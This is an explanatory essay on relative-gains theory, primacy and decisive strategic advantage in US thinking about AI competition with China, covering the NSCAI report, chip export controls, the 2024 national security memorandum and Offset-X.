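# Primacy and decisive advantage in United States strategic thinking about AI

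## What relative gains, primacy and decisive advantage mean

Since 2018, a number of American commissions, officials and private authors have argued that the United States must stay ahead of other countries, above all China, in artificial intelligence. Some want American companies and universities to lead the field. Others want AI to keep the American military clearly stronger than China's. A smaller group wants the United States to build superintelligence first, because they expect the first state that has it to be able to settle the world's affairs on its own terms. No single document sets out a doctrine covering all these positions, but their supporters all measure American success against a rival's and expect a lead to bring safety. Critics doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive or that racing for one makes a country safer, and they ask whose values a project built for dominance would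 serve.

Most of the vocabulary is older than AI and comes from the academic study of international relations, especially realism, which explains states' behavior by the absence of any authority above them. Realists call this absence anarchy, meaning that a state in trouble has no higher authority to turn to for help, not that there is chaos.

### Absolute and relative gains

A state's absolute gain is what it gets from a deal or a technology, whatever others get. Its relative gain is how much more it gets than its rival. If a trade agreement makes two countries richer, both make an absolute gain, but only the one that gains more makes a relative gain.

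Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gives the classic reason for states to care about relative gains. If two insecure states can split a benefit two to one, the state with the smaller share has to consider that its partner might spend the larger share on weapons and use them against it. So an insecure state asks who will gain more, even when both would gain.

Joseph Grieco used this idea to attack the neoliberal institutionalists, the more hopeful theorists of the 1980s. They held that international institutions could help selfish states cooperate, and they worried mainly about cheating. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that they had misread anarchy. Even a partner that keeps every promise can come out of a deal stronger than before, and that too is a danger. Grieco called states "defensive positionalists", by which he meant that they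 care more about keeping their rank than about gaining as much as possible. They will reject large absolute gains if a partner's gains are larger.

Grieco put the idea into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is the rival's gain, and k is the weight the state puts on the gap between them. U is what the deal is worth to the state once it has taken the gap into account.

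If a hypothetical agreement is worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China, then U = 3 − 2k for the United States. When k is 0, the United States considers only its own gain and values the agreement at 3. When k is 1, it values the agreement at 1 and still signs. It is indifferent at k = 1.5, and above that it refuses an agreement that would have left it better off. The general threshold is V divided by (W − V), so a narrower gap makes refusal less likely. If China stood to gain 4 instead of 5, the United States would refuse only if k exceeded 3. With the original gains, U = 5 + 2k for China, so the more it cares about relative position, the more it wants the agreement.

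The same arithmetic can make a loss attractive. Suppose that under a ban on selling advanced chips to China, the United States loses 1 and China loses 3. Then U = −1 + 2k, which is positive for any k above 0.5. A government that thinks this way will accept a loss to hold a rival back, and much of the American argument over export controls is about whether they do hurt China more than the United States.

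How much relative gains matter to a state therefore depends on k. Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies. He expected it to be higher toward a long-term adversary than toward a friend, on security than on welfare, for a state in relative decline, and where a country can easily turn its gains into influence elsewhere. American officials can find most of these conditions in the case of China and AI.

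*Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) sets out problems with the formula. One is that it does not compare a deal with what would happen without one, as a state should. A government may hate that an ally gains more from an alliance than it does, but still join because a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. In the imaginary case above, refusing at k = 1.5 makes sense only if refusal leaves both countries where they were. If refusal starts an arms race that leaves each of them 4 worse off, the deal remains the better choice until k passes 3.5.

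Lieshout also noticed that the formula allows more cooperation than Grieco's prose does. If a state gains 25 and its partner gains 60, with k at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state cooperates even though its partner gains more than twice as much. Lieshout considers this a defect. It could equally be seen as an improvement, because it makes concern for relative gains a matter of degree instead of the all-or-nothing rule in Grieco's prose.

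### When relative gains stop mattering

Much of the debate over Grieco's argument used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players can each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The political-science blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) gives a typical version in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player loses 10 and the defector loses nothing. Over three rounds, two cooperators lose 3 each and two defectors lose 15 each, a difference that gave institutionalists hope for cooperation.

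Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, and even that it helps to explain why anarchy so often resembles a prisoner's dilemma. But he argued that the effect is weaker if the underlying situation was not a prisoner's dilemma, and that it weakens further as more states are involved. The earlier example shows why if we add a third country that is also a rival of the United States and gets nothing from the agreement. The United States falls 2 behind China but moves 3 ahead of the third country. If it weighs the two rivals equally, their average gain is 2.5, less than its own 3, so the deal is worth taking at any value of k. When there are many states, one that refuses a deal also risks others making deals without it.

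*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) emphasizes the use of force more than the number of players. Earlier writers had mostly traced the dispute over absolute and relative gains to different assumptions about what states want. Powell's model keeps those wants fixed and changes the circumstances. When war is so damaging that no state could gain by using an advantage, states act as though only absolute gains count. When a state could use an advantage to attack successfully, the same states start to worry about relative gains. Drawing also on a later article by Powell, the 2024 blog post concludes that concern for relative gains is an effect of the security environment, so k needs to be explained rather than assumed.

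Grieco, Powell and Snidal then debated the importance of relative gains directly in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), though none of them claimed that relative gains never matter. Grieco objected that Snidal had chosen assumptions that avoided the realist case. He considered Powell's model constructive but said it left out other reasons for states to be sensitive to gaps in gains. Snidal responded with a further proof that the effect of relative gains shrinks as the number of states grows, without using the assumptions Grieco had criticized.

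Snidal's and Powell's replies point in different directions when applied to AI. American authors usually describe the contest as one between two countries, the case in which Snidal conceded most to Grieco. Powell's condition is harder for them to take for granted. Under it, the strength of the relative-gains argument depends on whether a lead in AI could be turned into a usable military advantage against a country with nuclear weapons, a question about technology and war that no theory of state preferences can answer.

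The blog post takes a harsher line than either. It argues that when states bargain over something important enough to fight about, every division is relative, because more for one side means less for the other. Its example is the 1993 border agreement, in which India accepted a status quo that China had largely imposed. That seems right for territory, but AI offers shared gains as well as relative ones. A drug that an AI system helps to discover cures patients in both countries, even though only one country can be ahead. The post also argues that a prisoner's dilemma in which one player can eliminate the other is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The prospect of future rounds does not restrain a player who expects to end the game in the current one.

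### The security dilemma

States can also make themselves less safe while trying only to protect themselves. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the standard account. One government buys missiles because it fears attack. Its neighbor cannot be sure of the motive, and missiles that deter can also strike, so the neighbor buys some too. The first government takes this as confirmation that its fear was justified. Both governments end up less secure after spending a great deal, even though neither wanted conquest.

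Jervis argued that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm, when mutual restraint brings large benefits, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. Later writers use the term "trust dilemma" for cases where both sides would prefer joint restraint to winning and race only out of suspicion. Two features of military technology also matter: whether attack or defense has the advantage, and whether an observer can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Combining them gives four possible worlds. Jervis thought the worst was the one in which attack has the advantage and the two kinds of force look alike, because a state that only wants safety must then behave much like an aggressor. In the best, defense has the advantage and a peaceful state can prove its intentions by the forces it buys.

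AI's place in this scheme is unclear. A system that finds flaws in software helps both the engineers who patch them and the intruders who exploit them, and the computers that run it look the same from outside. That suggests the second feature is unfavorable, whatever one thinks of the first. Theorists also disagree about whether an advantage for attackers is bad. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) uses historical cases and a formal model of two states to argue that a greater offensive advantage leads to better outcomes under certain conditions. This result does not overturn Jervis in most cases, but it does mean that "AI favors the attacker" is an incomplete argument for expecting worse outcomes.

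### Defensive and offensive realism

Realists disagree about how much power a state should want. Waltz's view is now called defensive realism. John Mearsheimer's *Reckless States and Realism* summarizes its assumptions: states are the main actors, no authority stands above them, and they want to survive. Waltz inferred that a state will try to be somewhat more powerful than its potential rivals, which improves its chances of survival but does not guarantee it. Defensive realists expect a state that grows too strong to frighten others into allying against it, so pursuing overwhelming power tends to be self-defeating.

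Mearsheimer's own theory, offensive realism, set out in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), holds that great powers can always hurt each other to some degree and can never be sure of each other's present or future intentions. Because a state cannot know how much power will be enough, it should gain more whenever the likely losses are acceptable, and it is safest when it has no equal in its own region. Mearsheimer thought global domination was practically out of reach, mainly because armies cannot easily conquer across oceans. He made an exception for a state with clear-cut nuclear superiority, which could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation. The strongest claims about superintelligence are, in effect, that AI could give a state comparable superiority.

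### Primacy and its rivals

A grand strategy is a state's overall idea of how to make itself secure. Primacy is the grand strategy of keeping one state more powerful than any rival and preventing a peer from arising. Barry Posen and Andrew Ross compared it with the alternatives in "Competing Visions for U.S. Grand Strategy" (1996), written after the Soviet Union collapsed, when Americans were debating what to do with their country's position. They described advocates of primacy as believing that peace among the great powers depends on the United States being much more powerful than the others, and therefore wanting it to discourage other states from becoming challengers.

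Supporters of selective engagement cared chiefly about preventing war between great powers. They would keep American forces in the regions where such a war might start and stay out of most other quarrels. Their strategy required the United States to be strong enough to influence events in those regions, but not to be unmatched. Posen and Ross also described cooperative security, which relies on international institutions, and neo-isolationism, whose supporters thought that two oceans and a nuclear arsenal already made the country very safe. The closest strategy to neo-isolationism today is restraint, which Posen himself later defended. Its supporters would cut overseas commitments and leave wealthy allies to do more to defend themselves. They accept the rise of other powers so long as none can threaten the United States at home or dominate Eurasia.

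Jervis had questioned the value of primacy a few years earlier, in a 1993 article titled "International Primacy: Is the Game Worth the Candle?" States once sought to be first because being second could mean defeat in a major war. If war among the developed countries had become very unlikely, he argued, then being first provided much less security than before, while the effort to stay first still cost money and annoyed other governments. Samuel Huntington defended American primacy in the same issue of *International Security*, predicting more violence and less democracy without it. Advocates of primacy can now fairly object that Jervis wrote before China became a rival, but someone who wants primacy in AI still has to name what it would secure that a strong deterrent would not.

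### The American aim of lasting superiority

American governments pursued lasting superiority for decades before anyone proposed getting it from AI. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. In spring 1950, Paul Nitze and colleagues at the State Department wrote NSC-68, a secret report to President Truman that called for a large military buildup. They argued that containing the Soviet Union without superior overall military strength would be a policy of bluff.

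The Soviet Union and its allies had more soldiers and tanks in Europe. Rather than match those numbers, the United States looked for technologies that would make up for them, an approach planners later called an offset strategy. The first, under President Eisenhower in the 1950s, relied on nuclear weapons. After the Soviet Union built a comparable arsenal, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and his research chief William Perry began a second offset in the late 1970s, with guided weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors. The United States demonstrated these technologies in the 1991 war against Iraq. By 2014 China and Russia had guided weapons of their own, and the Pentagon announced a third offset, in which Deputy Secretary Robert Work gave AI and autonomous systems a central place. The first two offsets each gave the United States an advantage, but its rivals caught up both times. Anyone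 who claims that AI will bring lasting superiority has to explain why rivals would not catch up again.

After the Cold War, the United States no longer had a stronger army to offset, and some officials made it their aim to keep it that way. In early 1992, Pentagon staff working under Paul Wolfowitz drafted a Defense Planning Guidance, an internal document that sets out what the armed services should prepare for. Its first objective was to prevent the emergence of a new rival on the scale of the Soviet Union. The draft also called for discouraging advanced industrial countries, many of them US allies, from challenging American leadership. *The New York Times* published extracts, several allied governments and members of Congress objected, and officials rewrote the text in milder terms.

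Ten years later George W. Bush's administration published a similar idea in its National Security Strategy of September 2002, which declared that American forces would be strong enough to dissuade potential adversaries from trying to equal or surpass the power of the United States. This version of primacy assumed that rivals would not try to catch up if doing so looked hopeless. China went on to build the world's largest navy by number of ships. That gives little support to the idea that a wide lead makes a determined rival give up, though one case does not refute it, since China might have built up even more against a weaker United States.

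### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all of that work. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs because AI does the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good published this idea in 1965.

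Mateusz, an author at the research group Convergence Analysis, describes how racing advocates understand the mechanism. In their view, AI systems become good enough at AI research to replace people as the main source of progress. The systems then design better successors, which design better ones. Each improvement brings a larger return than the same improvement in human researchers would, because the systems think quickly and a company can run many copies at once.

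The faster AI capability grows, the greater the advantage a small lead gives. If two projects follow the same path six months apart and capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower at any moment. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Some authors therefore treat a modest head start as a possible route to total victory.

The calculation assumes that capability is a single quantity and that the follower cannot copy, steal or buy what the leader has made. It also leaves out the time needed to turn a clever system into weapons and factories. Mateusz also stresses how little anyone knows about what conditions would start such a process or what limits would stop it.

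### Four different aims

American writing on AI often fails to distinguish between aims that differ greatly in what they require. Leadership is the most modest of them. A country leads when its laboratories and companies do the best work and other countries adopt its products and standards. That takes talent, computing power, money and customers, but a country can lead even while a strong rival is getting stronger. President Trump adopted this aim in his February 2019 executive order, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence."

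Military superiority means being clearly stronger than a rival in war, without necessarily being able to disarm it or dictate to it. Good AI models are not enough, because armed forces also have to buy the systems, test them and learn to fight with them faster than the other side does. The third offset aimed for military superiority, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) seems to as well. In that essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposes that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offer to share the benefits of the technology with countries that support the coalition. As Mateusz points out, a country might be sure of eventually winning a war against even a large alliance and still suffer heavy losses.

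Primacy also requires the United States to stay ahead of every possible peer for decades, in wealth as well as weapons, either by outgrowing rivals or by slowing them down. The 1992 draft Defense Planning Guidance states this goal most plainly. A country can have military superiority today and still lose primacy within a generation, as Britain did.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the definition that Mateusz quotes, it is a lead in technology and other respects large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination." No state has ever had such a lead. It would require overcoming every other power's means of resistance, including nuclear weapons, before the others could respond, and then keeping control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, describes a similar idea in his essay *Situational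 Awareness* (2024), where he writes of a "decisive economic and military advantage" for whoever gets superintelligence first.

Decisive military advantage falls between superiority and Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage". It means an edge large enough to defeat a major power with acceptable losses, including by neutralizing its nuclear deterrent. To do that, a state would have to overcome its rival's second-strike capability, the nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. Even then, it might be unable to run the world.

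Mateusz treats Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's, arguing that both authors want American values to prevail. This confuses the purpose of power with the amount of it. Someone can hope that democracy will spread and think that superiority, combined with trade and persuasion, is enough to achieve this. Amodei's offer to share benefits would also be odd if the coalition could simply give orders.

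Mateusz distinguishes more carefully between being much stronger and being able to impose one's will. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and by Mateusz's account all three wars failed. On North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, a small group of people with stone-age tools has driven off every attempt at contact. The wars are better evidence. Outsiders leave the Sentinelese alone mostly because they have little to gain and would do harm, as Mateusz partly grants, whereas in Vietnam the United States fought for years and lost tens of thousands of American lives trying to get its way.

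Mateusz separates four claims that advocates of seeking a decisive strategic advantage tend to make together. The first is that some AI system could give a superpower such an advantage. The second is that it would be good for the United States to have it. The third is that the country could build the system soon enough to justify the investment. The fourth is that the attempt would still be the best option after China and others had reacted to it, whether with a project of their own or, in the extreme case, with a preemptive attack. A reader can accept the first claim and reject the rest, and someone who wants only leadership doesn't need to accept any of them.

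## The case for keeping a wide lead over China, 2018 to 2024

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) made the fullest official argument for staying ahead of China. Congress created it in 2018 to advise on how AI could serve the country's defense. The commission wanted the United States to lead in AI and gain military superiority through it, and argued for this without assuming that anyone would build superintelligence. Its members approved their final report unanimously and submitted it on March 1, 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

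In *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, the peace researcher Michael Klare (2021) quotes Congress's instruction to the commission to consider how the United States could "maintain a technological advantage" in AI. Congress did not ask the commissioners whether the country needed such an advantage.

Members of Congress chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, and cabinet secretaries chose the other three. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Robert Work, who had promoted the third offset at the Pentagon, was vice chair. Four others held senior jobs at companies that sell computing to the government: Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Andrew Moore led AI work at Google's cloud division. Most of the rest came from universities, research institutes,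 government and investment firms.

### What the commissioners believed

NSCAI's *Final Report* begins with two convictions, one of which is that computers' growing ability to do work that had always needed human intelligence would change the world. A machine that can perceive, decide and act faster than a person gives its owner an advantage in almost any field, civilian or military.

The commissioners also believed that the United States was losing its position. They wrote that American technological predominance, which they called the backbone of the country's economic and military power, was under threat for the first time since World War II. They thought China could replace the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade if trends did not change. Schmidt and Work added in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that China was already a peer in many areas of AI and ahead in some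 applications.

The World War II claim is historically doubtful. The Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit in 1957, and Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips in the 1980s. The commissioners knew about the Sputnik scare, since they modeled one of their education proposals on a law Congress passed in response to it. Their claim is easier to defend if it refers to China's overall position. The Soviet Union never had a competitive civilian technology industry, and Japan was an ally, whereas China is a military rival with some of the world's largest technology companies.

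The commissioners also believed that AI gives large advantages to whoever moves first, because each advance helps to produce the next. But Schmidt and Work described AI as often open-source and spreading rapidly, which ought to help followers. The two ideas are compatible if the advantage lies in being able to keep producing new systems. Schmidt and Work worried that only a few big companies and powerful states could afford the computing power and data behind the largest breakthroughs. On that view, a country that can copy last year's system may still be unable to build next year's, and chips become the most important thing to control.

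### What they recommended

By 2021 American companies designed many of the world's best chips, but the most advanced factories were abroad. Schmidt and Work pointed out that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of cutting-edge chips. The commissioners wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in microelectronics. A generation in chipmaking has usually lasted two or three years, so this meant a lead of roughly four to six years. They proposed subsidizing American factories, which Schmidt and Work estimated would cost the federal government perhaps $35 billion, and working with allies to restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips.

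For research outside defense, the commissioners wanted the government to double its AI spending every year until it reached $32 billion a year in 2026, which implies about $2 billion in 2022. The money would triple the number of national AI research institutes and pay for cloud computing and data that researchers outside the big companies could use. Congress never came close to spending this much. In October 2024 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, complained that federal spending on non-defense research of all kinds had fallen that year.

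The third target was for the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. *AI and Warfare*, a chapter of NSCAI's report, defines this as giving military personnel basic digital skills, and the computing infrastructure and software to use AI throughout their training, exercises and operations. It gave the Pentagon until the end of 2021 to set goals for measuring progress and to design a network that all the services could share. One intended use was finding targets. Information about a target typically passed from a sensor through a series of people to whoever could fire at it, and AI could automate some of those steps or combine data from many sensors at once.

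The commissioners thought a shortage of technical staff was the greatest obstacle to meeting the 2025 deadline. They proposed a Digital Service Academy to train government technologists, a civilian reserve of part-time experts, thousands of fellowships and easier immigration for skilled workers. They also wanted a new White House council, led by the vice president, to run a single technology strategy.

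### A gap or a level

The chip target is a two-generation lead, so it depends on relative gains. If American and Chinese chips improve at the same rate, both countries are better off, but the United States is no closer to the target. It could also reach the target without improving its own factories if export controls slowed China enough.

The research target of $32 billion is an absolute amount, which would buy the same amount of science whatever China spent. The commissioners expected the results to improve health and living standards as well as security. Schmidt and Work wanted to "race together with partners" toward goals such as discovering vaccines, but said that the United States had to win the part of the AI competition that was intensifying its rivalry with China. Their distinction is close to Grieco's expectation that states worry more about relative gains in security than in welfare.

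The commissioners feared that the United States might get too far ahead of its allies. If allied forces adopted AI more slowly than American ones, the two might be unable to fight together, so the commissioners wanted to help NATO members and partners in Asia catch up.

Immigration is harder to classify. When a Chinese scientist settles in California, the United States gains a researcher and China loses one, which is a clear relative gain for the United States. But if the scientist does better work there and publishes it, people in both countries benefit.

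### Weapons, nuclear launch and talks with rivals

The commissioners did accept some limits on military AI. In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, they asked the government to declare publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same. They were unsure Russia and China would agree, because Russia had reportedly once installed a "dead hand" system to automate the authority to launch, and Chinese participants in unofficial talks had been reluctant to make such a promise. The commissioners also admitted that nobody could verify the promise, but they thought it would still help, because a government that believes its rivals keep humans in charge has less reason to automate its own launches.

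They called this a prisoner's dilemma, but it is closer to a trust dilemma, because a government gains nothing obvious by letting a machine launch its nuclear weapons when its rivals have not done so. As an exception, NSCAI noted that leaders might trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order, and that a political agreement would probably not change their minds. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is much of what the commission had wanted.

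The commissioners also wanted talks with Russia and China on crisis stability, a situation in which neither side feels pressure to strike first or escalate. They feared that AI would speed up fighting until leaders had too little time to stop it, or that a system would misread a signal. The United States already had a forum for such talks with Russia. China had resisted one for nearly a decade, though its experts had recently joined unofficial discussions about the safety of military AI. The commissioners even suggested sharing with both countries technology that prevents unauthorized use of autonomous weapons. A state that cared only about relative gains would not do this, but an accident with a Chinese weapon could start a war that hurt Americans too.

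Outside experts had pressed for some of these measures. Klare describes a meeting in November 2020 at which arms-control specialists told commission representatives that automated command systems might escalate a conflict before anyone understood what was happening. The specialists asked for human control over all nuclear decisions, automatic "tripwires" that would block any escalation humans had not approved, and talks with Russia and China. Klare reports that all of these recommendations appeared in some form in the final report.

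The commissioners refused to support a global ban on autonomous weapons. Governments had been discussing one at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on what an autonomous weapon was. Even with a definition, countries would need to inspect the code in each other's weapons, which no military was likely to allow. The commissioners also expected Russia and China to sign a ban and ignore it, so it would restrain only the countries that keep their promises. They left open regulating particular kinds of weapon if someone found a way to verify compliance, and recommended research on verification.

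The commission accepted an unverifiable promise about nuclear launches but rejected an unverifiable ban on autonomous weapons. Both positions fit Jervis's earlier argument that cooperation is easier when being exploited does little harm. The United States did not want to automate nuclear launches anyway, so it would give up little by promising not to, even if the other side cheated. But if it gave up autonomous weapons while China kept them, it might lose a war.

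The commissioners trusted their own side more, judging that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure safe and lawful use of autonomous weapons. They cited a 2012 directive that requires senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before it enters service. Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* argues that they should have examined the risk to civilians more closely. The user of such a weapon does not choose a specific target, so the unpredictability that the commissioners feared could cause escalation also endangers anyone nearby.

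### Arms racing and the commissioners' interests

Klare criticized the whole approach in The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*. He compared the commission's warnings to Cold War claims that the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union in bombers and missiles. The comparison damages the commission's case because the "missile gap" of the late 1950s turned out to favor the United States. Klare predicted that the commission's program would start an arms race with no clear end and take money from medicine and climate policy. He also expected it to turn leading universities into outposts of the Defense Department and drive out scholars with links to China. He thought that using private companies to meet military needs would make the United States more like China.

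Some of Klare's criticism goes further than the recommendations justify. The $32 billion was for non-defense research, and the commissioners opposed cutting off scientific contact with China. His concern about Chinese scholars was better supported. The commissioners wanted stricter visa checks, and the Justice Department was already running a "China Initiative" against economic espionage. It ended the program in February 2022 after several failed cases against academics and complaints of bias. Klare also questioned whether AI would decide future battles. The commissioners were sure that military advantage would depend on data, algorithms and networks, but in 2021 they had little evidence from actual wars.

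The commission had answered the charge of arms racing before Klare made it. Breaking Defense (2019) quotes an interim report in which the commissioners deny "glorifying the prospect of AI-enabled warfare." They argued that states almost always use new technology to pursue power, and that the choices of America's rivals obliged it to consider military uses too. But Chinese officials can say the same about the United States, and both governments could be sincere and still end up in the spiral that Jervis described. The commission's proposal for talks was a better reply because it at least addressed that danger.

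Other critics objected to the commission's membership. The companies that employed Catz, Jassy, Horvitz and Moore stood to profit if the government bought more cloud computing, and the commissioners recommended large purchases. In December 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle places on a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. CNBC reported the same year that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while chairing the commission. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had sued for access to the commission's work, and in June 2020 a federal judge ruled that the commission had to open its meetings and records to the public.

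The NSCAI commissioners' general defense was that they had consulted widely, through hundreds of discussions with ethicists, academics, diplomats, soldiers and entrepreneurs. This does not remove the conflict of interest, since the people consulted did not vote on the report. Still, Congress chose most of the members knowing where they worked, and in 2018 much of the country's AI expertise was inside a few companies. A financial interest is a good reason to check the commissioners' claims about government purchasing with special care, but it has less bearing on whether China was catching up.

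The Future of Life Institute (2020), which works to reduce extreme risks from technology, joined two research groups in complaining that the commission's idea of danger was too narrow and urging it to think well beyond "traditional strategic concerns." The commission devoted a chapter to making AI reliable, but it treated unreliability largely as an obstacle to adoption. Its main argument was that commanders would not use systems they could not trust and Congress would not pay for them.

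### From two generations to the widest possible lead

Sullivan shared the commission's view that the United States had been complacent. At the commission's July 2021 conference, he recalled that the country had more than 35 percent of the world's chip manufacturing capacity in 1990 and said that Americans had taken such advantages for granted (Sullivan 2021, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the National Security Commission*).

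Fourteen months later, Sullivan went beyond what the commissioners had asked for. He was speaking to the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. For years, American export policy had followed a "sliding scale" under which companies could sell China better products as technology improved, so long as the United States stayed a couple of generations ahead. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies*, said that this approach no longer suited the strategic environment and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

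Sullivan argued for a wide lead because he thought a few technologies matter far more than the rest. He named computing, biotechnology and clean energy, and suggested that 80 percent of success would depend on 20 percent of technologies. He also cited the recent controls against Russia, which he said had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. Export controls had mostly been used to keep technology from adversaries. Sullivan now called them a potential "strategic asset" that could impose costs on adversaries and, over time, weaken their forces.

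Sullivan was rejecting what he called a "relative" advantage, and a week before the new chip controls his colleague Tarun Chhabra described the aim as extending "absolute advantage," in a conversation transcribed in Brookings' *Global China* (2022). In academic terms, both were expressing a stronger concern for relative gains, not an interest in absolute ones. Under the old policy, a government that was two generations ahead could stop worrying about the gap, whereas the new policy counted every further widening as a success.

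Chhabra also explained how officials chose what to restrict. He said there was no point in blocking a technology that China could quickly reproduce or buy from a company in another country. The best candidates were technologies that take years of accumulated engineering skill to copy, and he considered chipmaking machines among the strongest. He did not rule out China building its own machines, but he expected that to be slow and extremely expensive.

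On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting sales to China of advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain equipment for making chips. In its announcement, quoted in Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), the department said that China was building extremely powerful supercomputers and that it wanted to limit China's ability to buy or manufacture high-end chips for military use. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor* calls the controls unprecedented and lists two features that gave them unusual reach. They applied to some foreign goods made with American technology, and they restricted what American citizens and residents could do to help Chinese chipmakers.

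The thresholds show how far policy had moved. For logic chips, which do a computer's calculations, the rule targeted factories working at 16 or 14 nanometers or below. Leading manufacturers had begun making such chips around 2014 and had since moved on to 10, 7 and 5 nanometers, so officials were trying to hold China more than two generations back. The limit was also fixed. If the United States is at generation 10 and China is at 8, a sliding scale lets China buy generation 10 when the United States reaches 12, which keeps the gap at two. If China has to stay at 8, the gap grows to four without any further action.

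That calculation works only if China cannot advance on its own. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometer chip made in China, well past the threshold. The controls had not stopped China's progress, but they may still have widened the lead, because Chinese factories were behind the leading edge and had trouble producing such chips cheaply.

Right after Sullivan spoke, William Reinsch, a trade specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, objected in *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag* that Sullivan had ignored the cost to American technology companies, which rely on export income. If a chipmaker uses its profits from China to develop its next product, losing those profits slows the United States too, and the controls could hurt the companies that are supposed to keep it ahead. Reinsch also doubted that allies would treat China as they had treated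 Russia, but the most important allies for equipment, Japan and the Netherlands, agreed in early 2023 to restrict some of their own chipmaking machines. The cost to American companies remained in dispute, and since 2025 Washington has permitted some AI chip sales to China.

### The 2024 memorandum

On October 24, 2024, Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, whose stated policy was to "preserve and expand" American advantages. The memorandum emphasized the new general-purpose models, which private companies had built mostly without government help, more than the commission had. It ordered agencies to speed up visas for AI specialists, help companies build data centers and the power supplies for them, and protect AI developers from foreign spies. It also made the AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department,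 the main contact for voluntary safety tests of the most advanced models.

Sullivan presented the memorandum to officers at the National Defense University. He argued that having the best models would not be enough if rivals deployed theirs sooner, a concern about readiness that the commission had also raised. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) was more open than the commissioners about how little anyone knew. Some experts had told him that AI would keep improving exponentially within the decade, and others that it would soon level off. He wanted a policy that would work in either case. A lead in deployment is useful even if progress stops, so pursuing one is easier to defend than pursuing a strategy that depends on an intelligence explosion.

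He also denied that safety and speed conflict. He argued that officials hesitate to use a system when they are unsure whether it is reliable, so clear rules should help them adopt it faster. His example was the early railroads, where safety standards allowed trains to run at higher speeds. This argument is plausible for an agency deciding whether to adopt a finished product, but less obviously true for a company deciding whether to delay a powerful model for more testing while a rival catches up.

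The memorandum gave cooperation a larger place than the phrase "as large of a lead as possible" suggests. It said that American success would also depend on leadership in developing global norms for AI. Sullivan reported that American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that China had co-sponsored an American resolution on AI at the United Nations. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, after leaving office, he summarized the approach as "compete like hell" while managing the competition closely enough to prevent conflict. He thought this approach could survive even very powerful AI. The Chinese government, however, had to judge American intentions partly by the chip controls, and it is hard from that position to tell whether the United States sought a wide lead for safety or for domination.

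### Offset-X

In 2022 the Special Competitive Studies Project turned the commission's military ideas into a proposed strategy. It was called Offset-X, after the three earlier offsets, and aimed to restore American military-technological superiority over China. Forces would spread out into small, networked units so that China could not destroy them all at once. They would team people with machines, update their software faster than the enemy and keep working after losing sensors or supplies.

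The project revised the strategy in September 2025 and set a less ambitious goal. Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues (2025) open *Offset-X Evolved* with an imagined war over Taiwan in 2027 that the United States loses. They then compare restraint, primacy and offset as grand strategies, and choose offset. They reject restraint because they think today's threats cross borders too easily. They reject primacy because overmatching every adversary would take enormous resources for many years, and they describe supremacy as "presently unrealistic." They want particular advantages in sensors, AI and autonomous weapons that would prevent China from winning the war it has planned for.

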